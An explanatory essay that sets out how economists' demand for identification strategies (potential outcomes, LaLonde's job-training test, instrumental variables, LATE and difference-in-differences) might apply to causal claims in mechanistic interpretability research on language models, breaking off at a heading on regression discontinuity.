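# What interpretability research can learn from economics' credibility revolution

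## What do economists mean by identification, and why would interpretability need it?

The credibility revolution is a change in how economists do empirical work that began in the late 1980s, largely among researchers who studied jobs, wages and schooling. It concerned claims about cause and effect, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment or an extra year of school raises pay. Economists came to expect anyone making such a claim to name and defend the source of variation behind it. Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, credit the change above all to research design, meaning close attention to why some people received a "treatment" (the cause under study) and others did not. Joshua Angrist shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics with David Card and Guido Imbens, and Hull, Kolesár and Walters (2022), in *Labour by Design*, trace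 much of modern practice to the three laureates.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field within artificial intelligence research, try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likens this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. These researchers too make causal claims, typically that some part of a language model produces some kind of answer. A few of them now argue that such claims need the sort of defence that economists learned to demand. That defence has to establish what economists call identification.

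### Estimand, estimator, identification

Suppose a town offers a free evening bookkeeping course, open to anyone who signs up. A year later, the people who took it earn more than the people who did not. The course may not have caused the whole difference, because the most motivated people enrolled, and they might have earned more anyway.

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to learn. "Whether the course raises pay" is too vague to be one. The average effect on the pay of those who enrolled is an estimand, and so is the average effect on the pay of every adult in the town if all of them had to attend. The two may differ considerably, since people who choose to enroll may gain more than those who would attend only if required. A council would need the first to decide whether to close the course and the second to decide whether to make it compulsory. *What Is Your Estimand?*,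 an article on quantitative research in general, recommends that researchers define this quantity in terms that do not depend on any statistical model.

An estimator is the procedure that turns data into an approximation of the estimand. One estimator subtracts the average pay of non-participants from that of participants, and another uses a regression that also adjusts for age and schooling. Both will produce a number from almost any set of pay records, even if that number has little to do with the course.

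Identification connects the two. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) surveys more than two dozen uses of the word in econometrics and gives a simple core definition. The evidence identifies a quantity if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data would determine a single value for it. Suppose we had perfect pay records for every person in the town, with no sampling error. If several different effects of the course would still fit those records, neither more data of the same kind nor a better estimator could tell us which effect is the true one. For this reason, Lewbel places identification logically before estimation. Lewbel also insists that identification always rests on assumptions, even in a pure experiment, so an economist who asks a colleague for "the source of the identification" is asking which feature of the data, under which assumptions, rules out the other values.

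### Potential outcomes and selection bias

Economists usually set out the problem in a notation that the statistician Jerzy Neyman devised in 1923 to compare crop varieties. According to the textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, Donald Rubin brought it into wide use in the social sciences from the 1970s. Each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what she would earn with the course, and Y(0) is what she would earn without it. The effect of the course on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe that difference, because she either takes the course or does not, so only one of the two outcomes happens.

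Harvard University's *Potential Outcomes and Causal Inference* (2026), a set of lecture slides, works through an invented example of four workers and a job-training scheme. The table gives the workers' annual pay in thousands of dollars.

| Worker | Y(1), with training | Y(0), without | Effect | Trained? | Pay observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 30 | 10 | Yes | 40 |
| Bob | 50 | 40 | 10 | Yes | 50 |
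| Carlos | 20 | 10 | 10 | No | 10 |
| Diana | 30 | 20 | 10 | No | 20 |

Training would raise each worker's pay by $10,000. But the trained workers, Anna and Bob, earn $45,000 on average, while the untrained workers, Carlos and Diana, earn $15,000, a gap of $30,000. The other $20,000 is the gap that would exist if nobody were trained, because Anna and Bob would still average $35,000 and Carlos and Diana $15,000.

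The same split holds in general. Write D = 1 for people who took the training, D = 0 for people who did not, and E[ ] for an average. The raw difference in means compares Y(1) among the trained with Y(0) among the untrained. Adding and subtracting the trained group's average Y(0) gives

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + { E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] }

The first term on the right is the causal effect on those who took the training. The term in braces is selection bias, the difference there would have been between the two groups if nobody had been trained.

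A researcher sees only the last two columns of the table, which are consistent with the true effect of the training but equally consistent with other effects. The training did nothing if Anna and Bob would have averaged $45,000 without it, and it accounts for the entire gap if they would have averaged $15,000. Even with data on a million workers with the same pattern of pay, the researcher couldn't tell which effect is the true one. This is what economists mean when they say a study lacks identification.

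Selection can also bias an estimate in the other direction, and by a lot. The National Supported Work programme of the 1970s offered up to a year of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners and former drug addicts, and a lottery decided who got a place. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalyse the records of 185 men who got one. When these men are compared with those who lost the lottery, the programme raised their 1978 earnings by $1,794. When they are compared with 15,922 men from a national survey, it appears to have cut their earnings by $8,497, and with 2,490 men from another survey, by $15,204. The participants had earned about $1,500 in 1975, while the men in the two surveys had averaged nearly $14,000 and $19,000. By the formula above, selection bias is roughly −$10,300 in the first survey comparison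 and −$17,000 in the second, several times the size of the programme's effect.

The natural remedy is to compare participants with outsiders of the same age, schooling and past earnings. Imbens and Xu call the earnings gap that remains after matching a statistical estimand, because ordinary data are enough to estimate it as long as comparable outsiders exist. They distinguish it from the causal estimand, which is the course's effect on participants' earnings. The two are equal only if, among people with identical records, taking part is unrelated to what a person would have earned without the course. In the bookkeeping example, that assumption fails if keenness affects pay and nobody has recorded it. Researchers can test the assumption indirectly, for instance by checking whether the course seems to "affect" earnings from before it began, but no data can prove it.

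A lottery solves this problem. When a coin flip decides who trains, the two groups have the same average Y(0) apart from chance, so the term in braces drops out and the raw gap estimates the average effect. It still doesn't show what the course did for Anna in particular. Without a lottery, an economist has to find another source of variation in who trains that can serve the same purpose, and explain why it can. That source of variation, together with the assumptions it needs, is an identification strategy.

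### What an interpretability researcher does

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers to predict the next word. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. They can record every activation and overwrite any of them while the model runs. Attention heads are among the components that produce activations, and they carry information from one position in the text to another.

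A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which urges the field to adopt the language of causal inference, uses refusal as an example. A researcher collects prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, then tests whether a probe can tell the two groups apart using the activations at some layer. If it can, this supports the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer, which is a statement of association.

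Activation patching replaces an internal value of the network with its value from another input, to see how the output changes. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component with its saved value, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift points to a component that carries information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model holds the language of the sentence. Researchers use the technique to claim that a component is sufficient for a behaviour (copying it in restores the behaviour) or necessary for it (overwriting it breaks the behaviour), but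 neither result implies the other.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Its training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity, and researchers hope that the resulting features will correspond to concepts a person can recognise. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that people use SAEs to support quite different claims. A feature may predict whether a text is positive or negative in tone, let a researcher change the tone of what the model writes, or be part of how the model judges tone. The training objective guarantees none of these claims, and each needs its own tests.

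A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. In one much-studied case, a competent model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this completion in the small language model GPT-2 to a group of attention heads. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit claim usually means that the components suffice for the behaviour, but not necessarily that they are the smallest set that does. Some recent work builds circuits from SAE features instead of heads.

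### Why "this component causes that behaviour" needs identification

The claim that an attention head produces the answer "Mary" is about what the model would have answered if the head had done something else. It has the same form as the claim about the bookkeeping course. Joshi and colleagues observe that this is true of most of the field's ordinary vocabulary. A researcher who writes that a circuit computes a function, that a head mediates a behaviour or that a feature controls a capability is asserting a causal influence inside the model. We can then ask her, as we would ask the economist, which quantity she means, over which prompts, and which other accounts of the model would have produced the same evidence.

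A probe's results can have a rival explanation much like keenness in the town example. Activations at some layer may predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes something else, perhaps the hostile tone of a request, that affects both those activations and the refusal. The layer under study would then predict refusal without causing it. A more accurate probe would not rule this out, just as a larger sample would not rule out keenness in the town.

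Patching rules out that rival explanation, because the researcher sets the activation herself. She can also measure the patch's effect by running the same prompt with and without it and observing both outcomes, which no economist can do with a person. But she usually wants to claim that the component plays the same role when the model runs unpatched, and that claim has other rival explanations. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from 2024 in which a patch changed the model's answer as expected, but through a route that the unpatched model had not been using. The patch combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that could change the output but was normally inactive.

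Disabling a component can also make it look less important than it is. When researchers disabled one of the important heads in the "John and Mary" circuit, a backup head took over much of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which such backups made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. They think the original head can usually still be detected because the compensation is incomplete, but its measured effect understates its ordinary role.

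An engineer who only wants a working control does not need to worry about identification, because a feature can steer a model reliably even when the explanation of what it normally does is wrong. Identification matters for anyone who claims to have found a mechanism or expects a finding to hold on untested prompts.

In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Lin and Liu (2026) write that econometricians still dispute identification but habitually do so over stated assumptions. They want interpretability researchers who make causal claims to state their assumptions too, because a high score on a validation metric (a measure of how well an explanation matches the network's behaviour in the tests run) doesn't explain why that score should single out one mechanism. The economic precedent may support their proposal less than it appears to. Economists adopted the rule of stating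 assumptions largely because they could seldom run the experiment they wanted, while interpretability researchers can run almost any experiment they can think of. Some economists also argued that the rule drew researchers towards narrow questions with clean answers. The value of the comparison therefore depends on whether stating and defending the basis of each causal claim made economic findings more reliable, and on whether the reasons it did or didn't also apply to a system whose every internal value researchers can inspect and change.

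## What convinced economists that their results could not be trusted?

Around 1980, economists usually tried to answer causal questions by fitting regressions to data that others had collected. A regression estimates how an outcome moves with one variable while holding the other variables in the equation fixed, so the estimate depends on which variables the economist includes. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) described colleagues who fitted perhaps thousands of equations and reported the one or few they liked. Readers knew this and discounted the results. "Hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously," he wrote. In a reply to Leamer, *What will take the con out of econometrics?*, McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985) found it hard to deny that applied econometrics was in poor health.

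### A death-penalty study in the Supreme Court

In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich published an analysis of American time series and concluded that executions deter a substantial number of murders. The US Supreme Court had in effect suspended the death penalty in 1972. When it let executions resume in 1976, in *Gregg v. Georgia*, it cited Ehrlich's paper.

Ehrlich was more careful than many of his contemporaries. He saw that the murder rate might affect the number of executions as well as the reverse, and that a third factor might affect both. He therefore used instrumental variables, which are variables that change the supposed cause and affect the outcome only through that cause. His instruments were past spending on police, total government spending, population and the non-white share of the population. Angrist and Pischke point out that he did not explain why these were good instruments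 or how they were related to executions. Police spending, for example, could easily reduce murders directly. Ehrlich discussed the choice at greater length only in later work.

The omission was normal for the time. Chan and Márk write in *The Use of Econometrics in Labour Research* that economists from the 1950s to the 1970s mostly treated instruments as a technical step in solving a system of equations, and gave less attention to why a particular instrument should work.

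For Angrist and Pischke, the main flaw in Ehrlich's study was that he never isolated a source of variation in executions that could reveal their effect on murder. His early critics focused mostly on other problems, showing that his result changed with the mathematical form of the equation, with extra control variables and above all with the years in the sample. The result seemed to depend on the 1960s, when executions fell sharply and murders rose. The critics thought other forces had pushed murders up in that decade, while Ehrlich replied that the 1960s supplied useful variation and belonged in the data. This argument came close to the flaw Angrist and Pischke identified, but both sides treated it as a question of which observations to keep.

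### Leamer's remedy

Leamer illustrated the underlying problem with the example of a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and concludes that bird droppings raise yields. Another farmer credits the shade, and no one can tell from the same data which farmer is right.

In his algebra, the yield Y of a plot depends on fertiliser F, light L and other influences U:

Y = α + βF + γL + U

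Suppose the researcher has not measured light, and light changes on average by r for each extra unit of fertiliser. A regression of yield on fertiliser then estimates β + γr instead of β. Leamer wrote the resulting uncertainty about β as S + M. S is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. M is uncertainty about the size of the bias γr, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The data contain no information about M, so the researcher has to judge it on other grounds. Random assignment makes M small, though Leamer insisted that no real experiment makes it zero.

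Economists filled this gap with assumptions that Leamer called "whimsical". They might include or omit data from the 1950s, fit a straight line or a curve, and control for a variable or ignore it, but they could seldom say why one choice was better than another. Leamer wanted them to report how much their estimates changed under different assumptions. In his method, extreme bounds analysis, the researcher divides the control variables into those that must stay in the equation and those that are doubtful, then reports the highest and lowest estimates that any linear combination of the doubtful variables can produce.

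Leamer tried it on the deterrent effect of the death penalty, using murder rates for 44 states in 1950. An ordinary regression on all the variables implied that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He then imagined five researchers with different views about which variables mattered.

| Researcher | Variables always kept | Murders prevented per execution |
|---|---|---|
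| Right winger | Punishment | 0.9 to 22.6 |
| Rational maximiser | Punishment, economic | 10.2 to 15.9 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −1.9 to 28.7 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −12.4 to 25.6 |
| Crime of passion | Economic, social | −4.1 to 17.3 |

For three of the five, executions might even increase murder. Leamer concluded that any inference from these data was too fragile to believe.

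The exercise was good at exposing fragile results, but a result that held up could still be wrong. States may have executed more people because they had more murders, a possibility Leamer acknowledged he had ignored. If so, even the rational maximiser's narrow range of estimates could be centred on the wrong number.

Research on schools had already run into the same problem. The Coleman report of 1966, a large American study of pupils' achievement, presented results with and without controls for family background, much as Leamer would later recommend. Many later studies found that children in smaller classes did worse on tests, even after allowing for demographic differences. Angrist and Pischke suspect that this was partly because schools often put struggling children in small classes. In 1997 Xavier Sala-i-Martin ran about two million regressions to find which national characteristics robustly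 predict economic growth. A characteristic that predicts growth in nearly all of them may still be a result of growth, or something else may cause both.

### LaLonde's test

Testing these methods directly required a case where the right answer was already known. Robert LaLonde, whose thesis advisers Orley Ashenfelter and David Card had raised similar doubts, found one in the National Supported Work programme, a 1970s job scheme that chose its participants by lottery. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) began by using the lottery to get a benchmark. The 297 men in the sample who won a place earned on average $886 more in 1978 than the 425 who lost. For women the gain, measured in 1979, was $851.

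He then replaced the control group, the people who had lost the lottery, with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). He also drew smaller groups from each survey that looked more like the programme's entrants, such as men who were out of work. He applied the estimators that economists were using to evaluate real programmes and checked whether they recovered the benchmark. These are some of his results for men, in 1982 dollars.

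| Estimator | Lottery losers | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | 886 | −15,578 | −8,870 |
| Same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | 798 | −8,067 | −4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth, 1975–78 | 847 | 425 | 1,714 |
| Same, adjusted for age | 856 | −749 | 195 |
| Adjusted for all recorded traits and 1975 earnings | 662 | −1,228 | −805 |

The choice of estimator hardly mattered with the real control group, but with the survey groups it could turn an estimated gain into a large estimated loss. The smaller groups helped, but not reliably. Estimates using one group of 128 men who had been out of work ranged from −$1,325 to $697. A more elaborate method, which modelled the decision to take part as well as earnings, gave estimates for men ranging from −$1,333 to $213.

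Economists had ways of screening out bad estimators. One was to check whether participants and the comparison group had similar earnings before the programme began, but LaLonde found that this check could reject good estimates and pass bad ones. One estimate for women was $870, only $19 from the truth, yet a careful economist would have rejected it because the two groups' earnings had differed by about $1,500 in 1975.

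Estimates that looked reliable but were wrong were more damaging. LaLonde compared the women in the programme with 118 female heads of household who had been on welfare in 1975 and out of work in 1976. The two groups had similar characteristics and nearly equal earnings in 1975. Seven estimators put the programme's effect between $2,915 and $3,145. The result passed the pre-programme check and varied little between specifications, as Leamer had said a believable finding should, but it was more than three times too large.

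LaLonde offered his test as an alternative to Leamer's sensitivity analysis. Wide extreme bounds gave economists reason only to suspend judgement, whereas LaLonde's comparison gave them reason to run more trials. By the time his paper appeared, an advisory panel's recommendations to the US Department of Labor had led to a tentative decision to use random assignment at some sites of the next federal training programme.

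Angrist and Pischke think sensitivity analysis did some good but was not what changed the field, and they note that Leamer did not call for trials or a search for natural experiments. This is slightly unfair to him, because he welcomed economists' growing use of experiments and wanted much more effort put into finding different kinds of evidence. But the procedure he gave them to copy was about lists of control variables. Angrist and Pischke also write as labour economists who took part in what followed, and they admit that every supporter has a different story of how it began.

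Strong criticism alone did not bring reform. In 1980 Christopher Sims argued that the large models then standard in macroeconomics relied on identifying assumptions that were not credible. Thirty years later, Angrist and Pischke still found studies built around a research design rare in that field, although a few had produced some agreement on the effects of monetary policy. Part of the reason may be that labour economists could check their estimates against results from random assignment, which macroeconomists could not do for monetary policy because no central bank had set interest rates at random.

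### Did better methods pass the test?

LaLonde had not tried every method, and he had only one year of earnings from before the programme. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported that newer methods recovered the benchmark. They retrieved LaLonde's data from old tapes and kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were known. They then estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his recorded characteristics would be in the programme, and compared participants only with non-participants who had similar scores.

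Their selection kept 62 per cent of LaLonde's male participants and raised the benchmark from $886 to $1,794. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) lists a third benchmark, $2,748, for another subset of the same trial. A method can therefore succeed on one subset but fail on another. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd argued in the early 2000s that matching had done so, and Imbens and Xu agree that modern estimators do not recover the benchmark for LaLonde's original men.

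Imbens and Xu also explain why success on Dehejia and Wahba's version is weaker evidence than it seems. Imbens and Xu kept only the participants and men from the surveys who had a close counterpart in the other group. With 164 participants and 164 matched CPS men, modern estimators gave similar estimates, close to the trial's estimate of $1,911 for that group. With 80 participants and 80 PSID men, the estimates were again similar, but all were negative, while the trial's estimate was $306. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the reason for that gap.

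Imbens and Xu then ran the pre-programme check by applying the same estimators to 1975 earnings. The trial data gave an "effect" of roughly zero, as they should. Every estimator that used comparison men from the surveys showed a large loss, including those that had done well with the CPS. Imbens and Xu conclude that the close match on 1978 earnings may have given researchers false confidence. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) repeats the main comparison with other software and finds the same difference between the CPS and PSID results. Its CPS estimates range from about $1,100 to $2,400, around a benchmark of $1,761. Most of its PSID estimates are near $1,000, well below a benchmark of $1,775 but too imprecise to exclude it.

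All of these studies reuse data on a few hundred men from one programme. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) instead used 37 trials of job programmes and the tax records of all American adults. A machine-learning model predicted what each participant would have earned without the programme, mainly from five years of work history, past industry, family circumstances and neighbourhood. The resulting estimates correlated at 0.93 with those from the trials.

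The newer nonexperimental estimates were still biased, and a formal test rejected the hypothesis that the bias was zero in every trial. But their typical bias was $1,717 a year, compared with $4,485 for the methods of LaLonde's day and $3,960 for Dehejia and Wahba's on the same 37 trials. With sampling error included, their typical total error was $2,073, about the same as the $2,126 for the trials themselves, which were much smaller. Larger samples alone hardly improved the older methods. The gain came from combining longer work histories with a model flexible enough to use them.

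The $1,717 is in effect an estimate of Leamer's M for one kind of programme. Leamer was right that researchers cannot measure this bias from observational data alone, and Chetty and colleagues could measure it only because they had trials to compare with. They do not expect the figure to hold outside job training. In a study of Facebook advertising that they cite, similar methods remained badly biased despite very large samples, because the researchers could not see the bidding data that determined who saw which advertisement.

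## What is a named identification strategy, and what does it buy?

Most studies have no trial results to check their estimates against, so readers have to judge a causal claim by the argument for it. A named identification strategy puts that argument in a standard form. The author states which lottery, law or accident gave a treatment to some people and not to others, and what must be true for a comparison of the two groups to show the treatment's effect.

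### An old concept and a new duty

Identification was already a formal term in the 1940s. Economists at the Cowles Commission, a research institute then in Chicago, wanted to know when they could recover each equation in a system from data produced by the whole system. Tjalling Koopmans, one of these economists, set out the problem in a 1949 article. The textbook example is a market. Each year's price and quantity mark the point where the supply and demand curves cross, and if both curves shift from year to year, the points trace out neither curve. Suppose rainfall changes the supply of wheat but has no effect on how much people want to buy at a given price. The changes in price and quantity caused by rainfall then trace out the demand curve. The assumption that rainfall does not enter the demand equation is called an exclusion restriction.

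Mathematics could show whether a set of exclusion restrictions was sufficient, but not whether it was true. An economist could meet the formal requirement just by labelling some variables "exogenous", meaning determined outside the system. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo complained that "most economists do not describe their design of experiments explicitly". Angrist and Pischke quote him and show that the habit lasted for decades. Two economists who re-examined Ehrlich's death-penalty study in 1980 did focus on identification, but they gave little justification for the restrictions they proposed in place of his. One of their instruments, like one of Ehrlich's, was the non-white share of the population.

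From the late 1980s, economists expected authors to use institutional facts to defend their source of variation, such as how a law worked, who drew the lottery numbers, or why an official could not have made exceptions to the rule. Angrist and Pischke searched the full text of economics articles for "identification strategy", "research design" and two similar phrases. They found 19 uses from 1970 to 1989 and 742 from 1990 to 2009. Growth in economics publishing explains some of the increase, and Angrist and Pischke concede that an author who writes "research design" may not have a good one.

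Most of this work uses one of four designs.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, the researcher assigns the treatment by lottery. The estimand is the average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], among the people who entered the trial, and the formula is the difference in means:

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0]

The lottery removes selection bias, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. The researcher can document the lottery but cannot fully verify what happens after it. The people who drop out before the follow-up may differ between the two groups, and one person's treatment may affect another person's outcome. Readers expect a table showing that the groups looked alike before treatment, and a count of how many people dropped out of each.

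The STAR experiment in Tennessee randomly assigned more than 10,000 pupils in kindergarten through third grade to classes of different sizes. Some pupils moved into smaller classes after being assigned, and others had no later test scores. Either problem could bring back selection bias, for instance if the most determined parents got their children moved. According to Angrist and Pischke, Alan Krueger's careful 1999 analysis allowed for both problems and still found clear gains in the smaller classes.

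Such problems undermined some earlier trials. In the 1970s, American governments tested a negative income tax, which pays people with low earnings instead of taxing them, but many participants dropped out or misreported their incomes. Angrist and Pischke accept that a good observational study can be more persuasive than a badly run trial.

### Instrumental variables

People who stay in school longer may also be more able or come from richer families, so comparing their wages with those of early leavers mixes the effect of schooling with the effects of ability and family wealth. Angrist and Krueger (1991), in *Does Compulsory School Attendance Affect Schooling and Earnings?*, used two American rules that together made schooling vary with date of birth. Most school districts admitted children to first grade only if they would turn six by 1 January of that school year, and most states required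 pupils to stay until their sixteenth or seventeenth birthday. Children born early in the year were therefore older when they started, and reached the legal leaving age after less time in school. Among boys born in 1952, those born from January to March entered first grade at 6.45 years on average, and those born from October to December at 6.07.

Quarter of birth is the instrument, Z. The formula divides the gap in outcomes by the gap in treatment:

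{E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]} ÷ {E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]}

The 1980 census gave Angrist and Krueger these averages for 327,509 men born in the 1930s.

| | Born January–March | Born April–December | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 12.6881 | 12.7969 | −0.1088 |
| Weekly wage (logarithm) | 5.8916 | 5.9027 | −0.0111 |

The men born early in the year had about a tenth of a year less schooling and earned about 1.1 per cent less. Dividing the earnings gap (−0.0111) by the schooling gap (−0.1088) gives 0.102, or roughly 10 per cent more pay for each extra year of school. An ordinary regression on the same men gave 7 per cent, and the difference is within sampling error. For men born in the 1920s, the instrument gave 7 per cent and the regression gave 8.

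The calculation assumes that a man's birthday affects his wage only through his schooling, and no data can prove this. Readers expect evidence that the instrument changes the treatment, and some test on people for whom it should make no difference. Angrist and Krueger supplied both. In 1960, in states where pupils could leave school at 16, 87.6 per cent of those who had recently turned 16 were enrolled, compared with 92.1 per cent of those who were still 15. In states with a higher leaving age, the figures were 91.0 and 91.6. For the other test, they used college graduates, who had stayed in school well past the leaving age, and found no relationship between season of birth and earnings. In the abstract of their December 1990 working paper, they already called their approach "a valid identification strategy" and explained in the same sentence that birth dates are unlikely to be related to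 other causes of earnings.

### Whose effect does an instrument measure?

The two rules changed the schooling of only some men. A boy who was going to college anyway stayed past 16 whatever his birthday, so he did not contribute to the schooling gap. Before the 1990s, economists often avoided this issue by assuming that the treatment had the same effect on everyone. In *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, Imbens and Angrist (1994) dropped that assumption and proved what the formula measures without it.

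Take an instrument with two values, such as a lottery that offers some people a place on a course (Z = 1) and others no place (Z = 0). Each person has two potential choices. D(1) is whether she would take the course with the offer, and D(0) is whether she would take it without. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- Independence: the instrument is unrelated to people's potential outcomes and potential choices.
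- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only by changing who takes the treatment.
- Relevance: the instrument changes the share of people who take the treatment.
- Monotonicity: the instrument moves people in one direction only, so that nobody who would take the course without an offer would refuse it because of one.

Under these assumptions,

{E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]} ÷ {E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]} = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D(1) = 1, D(0) = 0]

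The right-hand side is the local average treatment effect, or LATE. It is the average effect on "compliers", the people who take the treatment if they get the offer and not otherwise.

The proof is short. Independence and exclusion mean that any gap in average outcomes between the two lottery groups must come from people whose choice depends on the offer. There could be two kinds of such people, compliers and "defiers", who do the opposite of what the offer encourages. The gap in outcomes is therefore

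(share of compliers × their average effect) − (share of defiers × their average effect)

This difference can be misleading. If 30 per cent of people are compliers who gain 2 points each and 20 per cent are defiers who gain 3, the gap in outcomes is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, even though the course helps all of them. Monotonicity rules out defiers, so the gap in outcomes equals the compliers' share times their average effect. The gap in take-up equals their share, so dividing the first gap by the second gives their average effect. Relevance ensures that the gap in take-up is not zero.

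Of the four, only relevance can be tested directly, so Imbens and Angrist write that researchers have to argue for the others case by case. Angrist had used the Vietnam draft lottery to study how military service affected later earnings. The lottery assigned numbers at random, but a man's number could still have affected his earnings in ways other than through military service. Exclusion would fail if, for example, men with low numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft and earned more as a result. Monotonicity seems safe, because a man who would serve with a high number would presumably serve with a low one too.

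Monotonicity is much less plausible when two officials screen applicants for a social programme. Applicants may be assigned to officials at random, and one official may admit more people than the other. But the theorem also requires the more lenient official to admit everyone the stricter one would, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently.

### A worked example

Suppose the council now invites people to the town's bookkeeping course by lottery. Of those invited, 60 per cent attend, compared with 10 per cent of those not invited. A year later everyone takes a numeracy test marked out of 100, and the invited group scores 2 points higher on average.

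| Group | Share | Attends without invitation? | Attends with invitation? | Average effect of the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 10% | Yes | Yes | A (unknown) |
| Compliers | 50% | No | Yes | 4 |
| Never-takers | 40% | No | No | N (unknown) |

The invitation made no difference to the always-takers or the never-takers. The whole 2-point rise came from the compliers, who are half the population, so their average gain must be 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points.

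The average effect for everyone in the town is

0.1A + (0.5 × 4) + 0.4N = 2 + 0.1A + 0.4N

The lottery gives no information about A or N, because it didn't change whether those people took the course. The same data therefore fit different average effects. If the course would add 4 points for everybody, the average is 4. If it does nothing for the always-takers and never-takers, the average is 2. If it does nothing for the always-takers and would take 5 points off each never-taker, perhaps by taking up their time, the average is zero.

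Knowing that scores must fall between 0 and 100 rules out very little. Suppose the always-takers average 60 with the course and the never-takers average 50 without it. The always-takers' average without the course could be anything from 0 to 100, so their average effect, A, is between −40 and 60. The never-takers' average with the course could also be anything from 0 to 100, so their average effect, N, is between −50 and 50. The average effect for the whole town could then be anywhere from −22 to 28.

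The council can't list the compliers either, because one in six of the invited people who attended would have come without an invitation, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the rest.

Different instruments also have different compliers. Oreopoulos (2006), in *Estimating Average and Local Average Treatment Effects of Education*, lists studies of people who went to college because they lived near one, people who went because tuition was low, and people who stayed in school because the law required it. Each study's estimate may be correct for its own compliers and still differ from the others. Economists have since argued over whether effects on such groups are worth knowing.

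### Difference-in-differences

On 1 April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept $4.25. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states shortly before the rise and again seven to eight months after it. They counted each part-time worker as half a full-time one.

The estimand in this design is the average effect on the treated group after the change, here the restaurants of New Jersey. The formula subtracts the comparison group's change from the treated group's change:

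(treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

| Average staff per restaurant | New Jersey | Pennsylvania | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 1992 | 20.44 | 23.33 | −2.89 |
| November–December 1992 | 21.03 | 21.17 | −0.14 |
| Change | +0.59 | −2.16 | +2.75 |

Employment in New Jersey rose by 2.75 workers per restaurant, or about 13 per cent, relative to Pennsylvania, although the standard theory predicted a fall. (Card and Krueger report 2.76, from unrounded figures.)

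Staffing in New Jersey hardly changed, and nearly four-fifths of the estimate comes from the decline in Pennsylvania. The result therefore depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which here means that New Jersey's restaurants would also have lost about two workers each without the higher minimum wage. Nobody can confirm this, because nobody could observe New Jersey in late 1992 with the old wage.

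Card and Krueger defended it by pointing out that the restaurants belonged to the same four chains, the two states' economies were closely linked, and the region was in recession. They also noted that New Jersey's legislature had approved the increase in early 1990, when the state's economy was healthier, so legislators had not timed it to suit conditions in 1992. In March 1992 the legislators voted to spread the increase over two years, but could not override the governor's veto.

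They also used a second comparison group, restaurants in New Jersey that already paid $5.00 or more and so had little reason to react to the new minimum wage. Among restaurants with data from both surveys, this group lost an average of 2.16 workers and the Pennsylvania restaurants lost 2.28. The similar losses are good evidence that the decline in Pennsylvania was not specific to that state.

Another of their checks was weaker than it looks. They tested whether lower-wage restaurants in Pennsylvania, where the law had not changed, had grown faster than the rest. The estimate was −0.30, with a standard error of 22. The effect they had measured with the same variable across the two states was about 15, so the test could easily have missed a spurious effect of that size. When they compared restaurants only within the same part of each state, the estimated effect of the minimum wage was no longer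 statistically distinguishable from zero. The study is stronger evidence against a large loss of jobs than for a gain.

Readers now usually expect a long series showing that the two groups moved together before the change, which two rounds of interviews could not provide. Angrist and Pischke give the example of John Donohue and Justin Wolfers, who plotted homicide rates in Canada and the United States over more than half a century and marked when each country had the death penalty. The two rates rose and fell roughly together despite sharp changes in American policy, which suggests that those changes had little effect on murder. Econometricians later showed that, with more than two periods, the estimator itself can give wrong estimates when different places adopt a policy at different times.

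### Regression discontinuity

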